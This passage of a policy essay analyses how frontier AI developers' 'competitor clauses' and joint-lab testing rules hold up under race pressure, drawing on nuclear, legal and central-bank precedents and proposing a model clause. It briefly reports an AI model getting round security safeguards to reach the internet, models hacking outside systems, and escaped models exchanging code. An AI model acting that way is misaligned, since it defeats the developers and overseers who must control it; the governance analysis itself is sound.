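According to Williams and colleagues, a developer that wants to lower its safeguards without making the world more dangerous would have to establish that the competitor's model has crossed the threshold of danger, that the competitor lacks equivalent safeguards, and that lowering the developer's own safeguards would not meaningfully add to the total risk.

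Companies have trouble with the first of these even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. For a competitor's model, a company may have only press releases, research papers and test scores it can't compare with its own, and competitors have reasons to exaggerate.

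The second point is harder still to establish. Developers keep some safeguards secret, and testing a finished model from the outside will not reveal every precaution. A company that underrates its competitor's safeguards will think it has more room to lower its own. Uncertainty also compounds across the three points. If a developer is 80 per cent sure of each, and the chances of error are independent, it can be only about 51 per cent sure of all three.

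Whether total risk stays the same depends on the kind of harm. A terrorist needs only one badly protected model, so a second one may add little. Even this assumes that the terrorist knows which model is badly protected, can easily switch to it and would gain nothing from using both together. Williams and colleagues doubt the first two assumptions. They think the third is unlikely because models with different strengths can do more harm when used together.

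Accidents are different because their number grows with the number of users. Suppose two companies have 100 million users each. Good safeguards let a model seriously harm one user in a million, and weak safeguards ten in a million. If only the competitor's safeguards are weak, the two models harm 1,100 people. If the other company weakens its safeguards too, they harm 2,000. The second company's good safeguards therefore still protect 900 people when its competitor's are weak.

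The argument is weakest when applied to loss of control. If one careless model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping its developers' control, a second such model roughly doubles the chance that at least one will escape. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might make one another more dangerous, for example by exchanging code.

A joint lab's six-month test is mostly meant to guard against this danger. A rival programme's recklessness doesn't make a hidden fault in the lab's own model any less harmful, so the members could not honestly say that their shortcut adds no danger. To justify it, they would need the separate argument that a careless rival must not win, which depends on the odds in the race models.

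Even accurate comparisons could gradually weaken standards. If ten developers in turn each decide that a 5 per cent increase in total risk is too small to matter, the total rises by 63 per cent. Standards could also fall suddenly, because one defector can give every company with a competitor clause a reason to lower its safeguards at the same time. Williams and colleagues mention that legal liability might deter companies from doing this. A company that recognised a risk, protected people against it and then withdrew the protection because of a competitor would struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

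### Anthropic turns the exception into the rule

Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, said the company might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a "clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. Even then, the exception applied only if AI would help to stop it, and Anthropic promised to consult governments first.

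In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this clause with a much broader one, which it kept in its May 2025 revision. The new clause applied if a competitor had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The earlier clause had required the other developer to be a bad actor on the verge of causing a catastrophe. Under the new one, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own requirements, because it would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall danger and put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

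A forecast could trigger this clause, whereas OpenAI's requires confirmation that something has already happened. The duty to consult governments before acting had also become a duty to lobby one of them afterwards.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, completely changed the policy's structure. The company had previously promised to reduce its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever anyone else did. It now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the more ambitious industry measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

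Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on every developer, so one that paused while the others carried on could leave the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In the 2025 clause, Anthropic had instead reasoned that its own shortcut would add little danger. Its 2026 argument, that falling behind would itself be dangerous, is much closer to what the ten signatories of the joint lab's letter believe.

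An appendix then describes when Anthropic will still delay a "highly capable" model. For now this means one able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into a single year. Its promises depend on what competitors are doing:

| Competitors' position | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
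| Strong evidence that all who have one, or soon will, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it can |
| At least one is close and cannot make such an argument | No promise to delay |

The last row, which is not in Anthropic's own table, covers cases where neither of the other two applies. The joint lab is in this situation after the rival's announcement. A third commitment in the appendix covers a competitor that finds a better safeguard at a comparable or lower cost. Anthropic would make a significant effort to match that safeguard, but would not necessarily delay anything.

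Anthropic and OpenAI also treat missing information in opposite ways. OpenAI needs strong evidence about a competitor before it may relax its safeguards, so an announcement that nobody can check should not change them. Anthropic's promise to delay applies only when it has strong evidence about competitors, so an unverifiable announcement could end the promise by making it unclear whether Anthropic still had a lead. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in and will have to use its best judgement. OpenAI's wording is the better model for a joint lab facing a possible bluff.

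Anthropic's 2026 policy has one useful procedural check. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve the company's risk reports. But if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the report needs explicit approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help choose its directors. The report must also set out what the company knows about its competitors and what it has done to get governments to act.

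But the board only has to consult the Trust before amending the policy itself, so in principle it could remove the requirement for the Trust's approval without that approval. A joint lab could easily make the same mistake by giving its safety authority a veto over exceptions but only an advisory role in rewriting the rules.

Anthropic has a fair defence for what it did. A company cannot make its competitors stop, and a promise it expected to break under pressure would mislead the public more than an openly conditional one. This defence is weaker for states. The member states of a joint lab control exports and negotiate treaties, so they have other ways to respond to a rival before they need to change the test.

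### Reading a clause before anyone has used it

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it was preparing for had "not yet arisen". Even before a clause for such a situation is used, its published wording can establish who would make the decision, what evidence they would need, whether doubt favours caution or speed, and whether the public would find out.

Nobody can tell from the words "rigorously confirm" how hard the company would try. They might mean a month of investigation or an afternoon meeting, and the same executives would decide which. The European Medicines Agency kept its formal procedure in December 2020 but still brought its meeting forward by eight days. A developer might likewise follow its clause exactly while judging a competitor's safeguards a little more harshly than it would under less pressure.

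The history of the frameworks is better evidence than their wording, because it shows changes the companies actually made. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no competitor clause in their first frameworks but added one in their second. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon included one in their first frameworks, in February 2025. Anthropic's broader clause dates from October 2024, and all six clauses appeared within about seven months. Some of this may be imitation. OpenAI acknowledges borrowing other parts of its framework from Anthropic and Meta, and once one developer reserves the right to match a careless competitor, the others have less reason not to do the same.

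Anthropic's earlier policy included an exception for dealing with a reckless competitor, but the company never reported using it. Before such a competitor appeared, Anthropic rewrote the policy so that it would no longer need the exception. Similarly, leaving a competitor clause out of a joint lab's statute would add little safety if the members could insert one at their next meeting.

### A delay while others could carry on

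On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. Anthropic might wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

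No accident had forced Anthropic to delay training its latest AI model. Amodei told the public that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delay, describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral, so they did not depend on any competitor doing the same.

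*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that "a six-week delay is very substantial". That is reasonable in a field where leads are short, since six weeks would use up roughly 70 per cent of the lead of a company two months ahead of its nearest competitor.

Anthropic also said it would try out a 14-day waiting period, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). After training any model that "advances the frontier", it would wait that long before using the model in research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants legislation to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. The joint lab's six-month test is a much stricter rule of the same kind. The ten signatories ask for six weeks, which is three times Anthropic's trial period but shorter than the wait Amodei wants in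 law.

OpenAI had also slowed down. In September it delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own. They proposed limits, to be revised over time, on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models. Lotz notes that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

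So a leading developer can slow down without waiting for its competitors, although the reasoning in Anthropic's own February policy might have led people to doubt this. The case is weaker evidence about a lab under unanimous pressure. Lotz places Anthropic at the forefront of development, so it was not reacting to news that someone had overtaken it. Its management wanted the delay, so nobody had to impose it. Nor did the company face a fall in its share price, which rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened, although rumours of a breakthrough in breaking encryption had circulated that weekend and may also have affected the price.

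The same people could also end the delay. A harder test would come if a competitor released a much stronger model in December and Anthropic's customers, staff and new shareholders all began asking why the company's own model was late.

### Can good behaviour spread?

The delay is based on a theory that Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", which works in the opposite direction to a competitor clause. In this theory, a leading company that behaves responsibly attracts good staff, and its competitors copy it to win them back. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that after a few such conversations those companies become much more interested in that practice. He accepts that commercial pressure also drives a race to the bottom, and that a company at the front speeds up the whole field.

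Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting story but not the strategy. Mowshowitz argues that by racing towards superintelligence to set an example, Anthropic gives others a reason to race too, and that even the best current safety practice is "woefully inadequate". A company could also set the example from second place, as Amodei partly admits. In Mowshowitz's view, Anthropic sometimes, but not always, gives up revenue or part of its lead when its mission calls for it.

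Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, some because they thought it had pushed the industry closer to AI that builds its own successors. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day it went public. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. This criticism may have contributed to the delay, in which case outside pressure can encourage caution as well as haste.

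Amodei would slow down only to a point. He calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". According to Mowshowitz, Amodei's answer to the worry about China is that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees. This may well be right in December 2026, but the part of the argument that relies on the US lead gets weaker as that lead shrinks, just as the time for caution in Forethought's plan gets shorter.

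### Can anyone stop a release under the White House accord?

The American government's main answer to the safety failures of 2026 was an agreement with the companies. On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

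- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives all the reports and makes sure the company acts on them

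As Mascellino describes them, none of these layers gives anyone a new power to stop a release. The auditor assesses and reports. The board committee has the strongest position because a board can order managers to hold a model back, but boards could do that before the accord. The government gave itself no veto, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

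An agreement like this doesn't need a competitor clause, because a signatory that felt threatened by a rival could do less than it promised and the others would have no legal remedy. President Trump, who would have to complain, also favours speed. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump increasingly regards American dominance in AI as central to his legacy.

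The signatories disagreed about what the accord had achieved. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. This is a good question, though Desai's own firm sells AI audits.

On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, it shows the weakness of the first two layers, because executives can carry on even after their own staff find and report a problem. The outside auditor and the board committee exist for that situation, but they would have to learn of the warning in time and be willing to object publicly.

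In his November essay Amodei asked Congress to go much further and require testing by government agencies or organisations they license. According to Ortutay, he also wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Someone outside the company could then block a model, and a single company worried about competitors could no longer exempt itself. A government that felt it was losing to China could still repeal the law or pressure the agency.

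### A European deadline moves

Competition has also put pressure on binding law. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or judges borrowers, were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A spokesman for the European Commission replied that there would be no pause or grace period.

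On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties until the necessary technical standards were ready, or until December 2027 at the latest. For AI inside products that other safety laws already cover, such as machinery, the latest date would be August 2028.

The Commission had two genuine reasons for proposing a later date. The standards that would tell companies how to comply were badly late, which made the original date hard for anyone to defend. The proposal was also part of a package meant to cut costs for business, after a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China. As with the vaccine meeting in December 2020, a technical reason allowed officials to do what they were already under political pressure to do.

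The Commission could not move the dates without the approval of the European Parliament and a qualified majority of the member governments. This is a stronger safeguard than needing a company board's approval, but it protects a deadline only while enough of those voters want to keep it. The companies also benefited because the duties had not yet begun, so nobody could point to a person who would lose protection they already had.

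The postponement is only partly comparable to the case of a joint lab's test. The Commission did not change the starting date for the separate duties on makers of general-purpose models, which had begun to apply in August 2025. Delaying a rule on recruitment software could harm many people, but it would not leave an undertested frontier model uncontained inside a research lab.

### A deadline for the reactor regulator

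The United States went further with its nuclear regulator. On 23 May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's licensing work, to decide within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor, and within a year on any application to keep an existing one running.

He justified this by accusing the commission of being slow and of trying to protect people from tiny risks without weighing the drawbacks of doing without nuclear power. He also argued that more reactors would free the country from dependence on "geopolitical rivals" and supply energy-hungry industries, including AI. He wanted American nuclear capacity to rise from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050.

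Time limits do not by themselves lower a safety standard, but the FDA's last-minute approvals are a reason to be wary of them. One advantage of a reactor licence over a drug approval is that inspectors can keep watching the plant during construction.

Besides setting a deadline for decisions, Trump ordered the commission to reconsider its assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, carries some risk, and to rewrite its rules with help from White House officials. A regulator in that position has less time to decide, looser standards to apply and less independence from the White House.

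Three weeks later Trump dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, a Democrat and former chairman. Congress had allowed presidents to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Hanson said he was dismissed without cause. The other commissioners could understand from this, without a letter with ten signatures, what might happen to them if they missed a deadline.

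In the same order, Trump told the commission to cut the staff and work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the legal minimum. The committee's members had doubted the reactor near Detroit in 1956. Trump could not abolish the committee by order because Congress had made it permanent in 1957.

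## Which legal provisions survive when every member wants speed

The nine members of a joint lab would have no Congress above them to protect a safety committee. Acting together, they could change any rule in the statute unless the founders had given somebody outside the lab a say. Lawyers have long tried to write rules that last through emergencies, and wars and scares have tested several of them.

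### Exemptions with a time limit

A legislature that expects emergencies can write a limited exception in advance. The US Clean Air Act requires federal bases and laboratories to follow pollution rules. In 1970 Congress let the president exempt them, and in 1977 it extended this power to whole classes of military equipment, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code.

Under the U.S. Code's *42 USC 7418*, the president must find that an exemption is in "the paramount interest of the United States". Every January, the president must report the past year's exemptions to Congress, with reasons. An exemption for a particular facility lasts at most a year, according to *Title 42 The Public Health and Welfare*, but the president can grant another if they make a new finding.

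The Noise Control Act has a similar exemption, but the president can't grant it because a facility lacks the money to comply, unless the president has asked Congress for that money and Congress has not provided it. A joint lab's statute should copy this rule, so that members that had refused to pay for enough testers could not then cite slow testing as a reason for an exemption.

The time limits have a mixed record. In 1980 President Carter exempted Fort Allen, a military base in Puerto Rico where the government wanted to house Cuban and Haitian refugees, and President Reagan renewed the exemption a year later. That exemption was public and limited to one place and one problem. But the federal waste law has an almost identical clause, which President Clinton used in 1995 for the secret air base at Groom Lake, Nevada, after workers sued over the burning of hazardous waste there. He and then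 George W. Bush renewed that exemption every year, so the limit required little more than an annual signature.

Presidents can also look for a provision with looser conditions. In April 2025 Trump excused dozens of coal-fired power stations from new limits on mercury, using a part of the Clean Air Act that allows exemptions for private plants for two years at a time. He had to find that the technology to comply was not available and that national security justified the exemption, but he made both findings himself. The U.S. Senate's *To amend the Clean Air Act* (2026), a bill by Senators Whitehouse and Schiff, would require Congress to approve certain exemptions.

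An expiry date on an exemption would still improve on Roosevelt's suspension of the load lines and on the postwar maritime clauses, which had none. But it does little to restrain unanimous members, who can renew an exemption as often as they like and would be reporting their reasons to themselves. Expiry dates also work better for smoke than for AI. When a chimney's exemption ends, the owner can clean up the smoke from then on, but a model that researchers have used for a year may already have caused damage.

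### A list of things no emergency can suspend

Under Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), a government that has officially proclaimed an emergency that "threatens the life of the nation" may suspend some rights, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. It must immediately tell the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has suspended and why. It may never suspend the right to life, freedom of thought and religion, the right to recognition as a person before the law, or the bans on torture, slavery, imprisonment for debt and retroactive punishment.

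Governments do not always give notice, even though it takes almost no effort. In April 2020 the UN committee that monitors the covenant complained that several countries had taken drastic measures against Covid-19 without notifying anyone.

The list itself is stronger, but governments can get round it by redefining words. In August 2002, lawyers at the US Justice Department, including John Yoo, advised that physical pain amounted to torture under American criminal law only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. CIA interrogators waterboarded prisoners, and the government never announced an exception to the ban on torture. The government withdrew the advice in June 2004, after newspapers obtained it. A joint lab's list should therefore use terms that are hard to redefine, such as a number of weeks or a named set of tests, and the safety authority should publish any legal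 advice about what they mean.

The best protection for the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is the number of countries that belong to it. When North Korea announced in 1997 that it was leaving, the UN Secretary-General replied that it could do so only if every other party agreed. There were about 140 parties then, and there are more than 170 now. That many governments could not agree within ten days, although nine frightened ones can.

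The founders of a joint lab could put a few core rules, such as a minimum test length, in a separate treaty open to every country. Even if all nine members wanted to drop a rule, they would need the consent of dozens of states that had no stake in the lab's schedule. Those states would probably want something in return, such as access to the lab's models, and negotiating the treaty could take years.

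### Votes that get harder to win

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) that emergency powers should become harder to extend as time passes. After a terrorist attack, the government could act alone for a week or two. It would then need a majority in the legislature to continue for two or three months, and after that a larger majority at each vote. A joint lab with nine members could adapt the scheme like this:

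| Vote | Share required | Members required |
|---|---|---|
| To start | More than half | 5 |
| After two months | 60 per cent | 6 |
| After four months | 70 per cent | 7 |
| After six months, and every two months from then on | 80 per cent | 8 |

A unanimous group passes every one of these votes, so the rising thresholds start to matter only when members disagree. Suppose all nine members support a suspension at first, and each has a one in ten chance of changing its mind every two months. The suspension has about a 25 per cent chance of getting through the six-month vote, compared with 93 per cent if every vote needed only a simple majority. If the members follow the same news and change their minds together, the chance is 73 per cent under either rule. The thresholds therefore help most when governments reach their own conclusions, which the ten signatories have not done.

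South Africa's constitution has a simpler version in section 37. A state of emergency lasts 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and every extension after the first needs the votes of 60 per cent of the members. When Covid-19 arrived, the government instead declared a state of disaster under an ordinary law that let a minister extend it a month at a time. The government kept it in place from March 2020 to April 2022 without having to win any of those votes.

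Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, argue in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that law hardly restrains presidents in a crisis, because only the executive can act fast enough and legislators and judges defer to it. They think public opinion and the need to stay credible restrain presidents far more. The record of the National Emergencies Act of 1976 supports their argument. The Act requires Congress to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency, but Congress ignored this duty for decades, and presidents have renewed an emergency over Iran every year since 1979. When Congress voted in 2019 to end Trump's emergency over the border wall, he vetoed the resolution.

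Vermeule had already argued in *Self-Defeating Proposals* (2006) that if politicians panic as badly as Ackerman fears, there is little reason to expect them to adopt his scheme or obey it. The objection is strong but seems too sweeping. Ackerman's scheme would be adopted in calm times, and the South African government had to find another law before it could avoid the vote. A statute that left the members no other route would be harder to evade. Posner and Vermeule also think reputation works where law does not, which is a reason to publish each member's vote.

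The more serious problem for a joint lab is that Ackerman's scheme is weakest at the start, because he wanted to stop emergency powers from becoming permanent. The ten signatories want one early approval and need no extension after that. Repeated votes would restrain them only if the early approval kept expiring.

### A central bank in two wars

A founder might hope that experts with secure jobs and their own budget would resist the pressure without outside help. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had more independence than most agencies when the United States entered the Second World War. A 1935 law had removed the Treasury Secretary from its board.

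In April 1942 the bank nevertheless agreed to hold the interest rate on short-term government debt at 0.375 per cent. It also kept long-term rates at or below 2.5 per cent, so that the Treasury could borrow cheaply for the war. To hold a rate down, the bank had to buy any government debt that others would not buy at that rate, and it paid with newly created money. It therefore gave up most of its control over inflation. The bank's officials accepted that paying for the war came first, so nobody had to change the law.

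The arrangement lasted long after the war. The Federal Reserve freed short-term rates in 1947 but kept holding down long-term ones. The Korean War began in June 1950, and by February 1951 consumer prices were rising at an annual rate of about 21 per cent. Truman still wanted low rates. Hetzel and Leach, in *The Treasury-Fed Accord* (2001), quote his warning to the Federal Reserve's chairman that a fall in bond prices would be "exactly what Mr. Stalin wants".

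In early 1951, the Federal Reserve's overseers disagreed about its policy. Senator Paul Douglas, an economist from President Truman's party, openly supported the Federal Reserve. On 31 January Truman called its whole policy committee to the White House, and his staff announced that the committee had promised to keep supporting government bonds. Marriner Eccles, a board member, gave reporters the committee's record of the meeting, which contained no such promise. On 4 March the Treasury and the Federal Reserve announced an agreement that freed the Federal Reserve to set its own policy.

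The law on the Federal Reserve's independence was essentially the same in 1942 and 1951, and the country was at war both times. The main differences were that by 1951 part of Congress backed the bank and voters could see prices rising. A joint lab's safety authority with secure jobs but no outside veto would probably behave the same way, giving in while its members agreed and recovering once they disagreed. But the Federal Reserve waited nearly nine years, and a six-month test would be over long before then.

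Job security would still be worth having, because the bank kept the staff and powers it needed to recover. Eccles's leak also suggests a simple addition to the statute, giving the safety authority the right to publish its own record of any meeting with the members or the management.

### ITER and the French regulator

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, is the closest thing to a joint laboratory whose work an outside body can veto. Its seven members are China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. Europe pays almost half the construction cost.

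The members could have written their own safety rules. Instead, under Article 14 of their agreement, which appears in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), the organisation must obey French law on nuclear safety, radiation and licensing. Other articles protect this arrangement:

- The organisation's legal immunities do not reduce its duty to obey those laws.
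- The members' council can't decide a question about Article 14 without Euratom's agreement.
- An amendment needs a unanimous recommendation from the council and then ratification by every party.
- Any party except Euratom, the host, can leave after ten years.

The nuclear regulator, then called ASN, approved ITER's design in 2012 but kept several "hold points", stages the builders cannot pass without its permission. Perrier (2022) explains in *Tokamak assembly hold point* that one of these prevents ITER from welding together the first two sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will contain the fusion reaction. Perrier, ITER's head of safety, calls this welding irreversible.

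ITER asked for permission in February 2021 and expected to have it by 1 February 2022. A week before that date, ASN (2022) refused. It gave several reasons:

- ITER expected more neutrons over the reactor's life than the maximum it was supposed to design for.
- ITER's radiation maps did not show that workers would be adequately protected, partly because it had not properly allowed for materials becoming more radioactive over time.
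- The design of the radiation shielding was unfinished.
- The calculations for the building left out recent changes in weight and damage that ITER had already found, such as a gap between the concrete base and some of its earthquake supports.
- The first two sections of the vessel had the wrong dimensions, so the planned welding might not work.

More shielding could protect the workers, but it would add weight to a base whose strength ITER had not yet demonstrated. ASN had allowed ITER to pour that part of the base in 2014 on condition that it checked the loads before assembly, and ASN enforced that condition almost eight years later. The safety of the reactor near Detroit had depended on the same kind of postponed condition.

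Perrier hoped to send the regulator the key answers within months and wrote that the refusal had not yet delayed assembly. In May 2022 ITER lowered its first module, a vessel section with its magnets and thermal shield, into the reactor pit without welding it. ITER later had to lift the module out because its dimensions were wrong and corrosion had cracked pipes in the thermal shield (World Nuclear News, *ITER component removed for repairs*). The director, Pietro Barabaschi, said, "It is happening at a moment we can fix it" (World Nuclear News, *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak*, 2022).

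The cracked pipes are a good argument for hold points. ASN's letter had not mentioned them, but ASN had stopped the welding for other reasons, so ITER could still take the module apart. A long test of an AI model could likewise keep a decision reversible until somebody finds a fault that nobody was looking for.

### Nearly five years later

*Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development* (Barabaschi, 2025) reports that ITER restarted assembly in September 2024 and had repaired four of the nine vessel sections by mid-2025. Barabaschi writes that the project has regained the regulator's trust.

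Trust has not yet led to permission to assemble the vessel. In its report on 2022, ASN asked for an entirely new application based on a finished design. ITER has since said that it cannot yet make a conclusive safety case for the project's whole life. It has proposed making the case in stages, using what it learns in each phase to justify the next. In its report on 2025, the regulator, now called ASNR, confirmed that ITER still needed its permission and planned to apply in 2026. It also found that ITER was not paying enough attention to the effects of its many technical changes.

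Meanwhile ITER has kept lowering modules into the pit without welding them. Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'* (2026), a news report in Korean, states that seven of the nine had been lowered by 27 November, with the last two due by mid-2027. The seventh weighed about 1,400 tonnes with its lifting gear. Justice Douglas's worry about momentum applies here too, since refusing permission now would be much more awkward than it was when the pit was empty.

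The regulator has also been flexible. In April 2026 it agreed to exempt the vessel from the rules on pressure equipment, according to Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026). Those rules were written for conventional reactors, where pressure is the main load, whereas magnetic forces strain ITER's vessel far more than pressure does. The regulator still oversees how ITER designs, makes and monitors the vessel. It granted the exemption for this technical reason and not because the members wanted to save time, though they welcomed the savings in time and money, according to the ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026).

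ITER is the best evidence that an outside veto can stop a project even when all its members and its management want to go ahead. But the pressure on ASN was mild, because no rival was about to win anything by building a fusion reactor first, the project was already years late, and the faulty parts would have caused a long delay anyway.

### When the host wants speed too

The same arrangement looks much weaker if the host is one of the governments that signed the letter. ITER must obey French law, which France can change without asking the other members.

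France has recently changed its regulator, although not because of ITER. Until 2025 one body, IRSN, assessed nuclear risks and another, ASN, made the decisions. Early in 2023 the government unexpectedly proposed merging them. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the government wanted to strengthen the regulator's independence and resources. The lower house rejected the merger, but the government tried again and parliament passed it in April 2024.

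The French Senate's summary *Adapter la sûreté nucléaire aux enjeux de notre décennie* (2024) lists the supposed advantages of merging France's nuclear safety regulator with its technical expert institute. The merger would avoid delays from friction between the two bodies and help French start-ups in a technology race against other nuclear powers. The senators also saw risks. The bill would have kept assessment separate from decision-making in only about 30 of the roughly 300 cases a year that needed expert assessment. The senators extended the separation to all of them and required the regulator to publish its experts' findings.

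There is no sign so far that the merger has made the regulator more lenient with ITER. The regulator carried out five inspections in 2025, according to the ITER Organization's *Rapport d'information 2025 sur la sûreté nucléaire et radioprotection du site ITER* (2026). But the pressure for speed has continued. A draft decree would speed up and simplify licensing for small and innovative reactors, and Global Chance (2026), a French group critical of the nuclear industry, objects to it.

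The merger also shows how slow the legal route can be. About 15 months passed between the government's first proposal and the law of May 2024, and ASNR began work only in January 2025. If a host had to pass a similar law to shorten a six-month test, the test would end long before the law passed. But a frightened government would look for something quicker, such as replacing the head of the regulator, or declaring the lab a military site so that different rules apply, as they already do to France's nuclear defence installations.

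A joint lab could give the veto to a regulator in a country that is neither a member nor the host. It could also require the approval of two regulators in different countries. If each had a 60 per cent chance of giving way and they decided independently, both would give way 36 per cent of the time. But they would be reacting to the same news, so the chance of both giving way would be higher.

Nobody can move ITER's fusion reactor out of Provence, but a member of a joint AI lab could copy a model's weights to a data centre in another country within hours. The outside regulator would therefore need some physical control over the model, such as part of the key that decrypts its weights, as well as legal power over the lab's building.

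### Proving that the rival is ahead

None of these devices addresses the reason for the hurry, which is a claim about the rival. A statute could put the burden of proof on whoever wants to shorten a test, so that the test continues unless an independent assessor confirms the claim. OpenAI's competitor clause is similar, except that OpenAI confirms the claim itself.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar division of work for an American AGI project. A "Geopolitics Division" would monitor adversaries, and a separate team would estimate the danger from the project's own models without deciding how to respond. The separation matters because people who have already decided to go ahead may adjust their estimates to support that decision. A joint lab's assessor could study the rival's chip purchases and electricity use, test any models the rival had released, and question its former staff.

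Even a fairly unreliable assessor would help. Suppose announcements like the rival's are true 30 per cent of the time, and the assessor confirms 80 per cent of the true ones and 20 per cent of the false ones. A confirmation then raises the chance that the claim is true to 63 per cent, and the lack of one lowers it to about 10 per cent. Members who shorten the test only after a confirmation will still sometimes be wrong, but much less often than if they acted on the announcement alone.

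Governments can bypass an independent assessor by choosing people who already agree with them. In 1976 the CIA let Team B, a panel of outside experts picked largely for their hawkish views, make a competing estimate of Soviet strength. Team B predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 500 of a new bomber by 1984, more than twice as many as it actually had.

Governments can also ignore a good assessor. In November 2002 the UN Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1441, which sent inspectors back to Iraq and required them to report their findings. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He was right, but the United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. The inspectors' findings could influence the decision to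 invade but could not prevent it. In a joint lab, an approval should have no legal effect until the assessor confirms it.

### A model clause

A short clause could combine the most useful of these devices. It would apply whenever the members wanted researchers to start using a model before the end of a required test:

1. The safety authority may approve early use only if at least six of the nine members request it in writing.
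2. An independent assessor shall report on the rival programme within 30 days of the request. If the assessor does not confirm the claimed advance, the safety authority shall refuse.
3. Early use may not begin until half the required test is complete. The rest of the test shall continue during early use.
4. An approval lasts one month and covers only work that the safety authority can stop at once. The first renewal needs seven members' votes and each later renewal needs eight.
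5. The safety authority shall publish every request, report, vote and approval within seven days, leaving out only details that would help someone build or steal a model.
6. An approval takes effect only if the outside reviewer consents. The reviewer shall hold part of a key without which the model cannot run outside the test computers.
7. No change to this article applies to a model already in training or under test. Any change needs the consent of the reviewer's state, which holds this as a permanent right.

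The outside reviewer would be a regulator in a country that was neither a member nor the host. Scientific academies in other countries would appoint the assessor, and the founders would pay for the assessor in advance through a fund that the members could not take back. The publication rule extends the 1957 American requirement that the reactor committee's reports be published.

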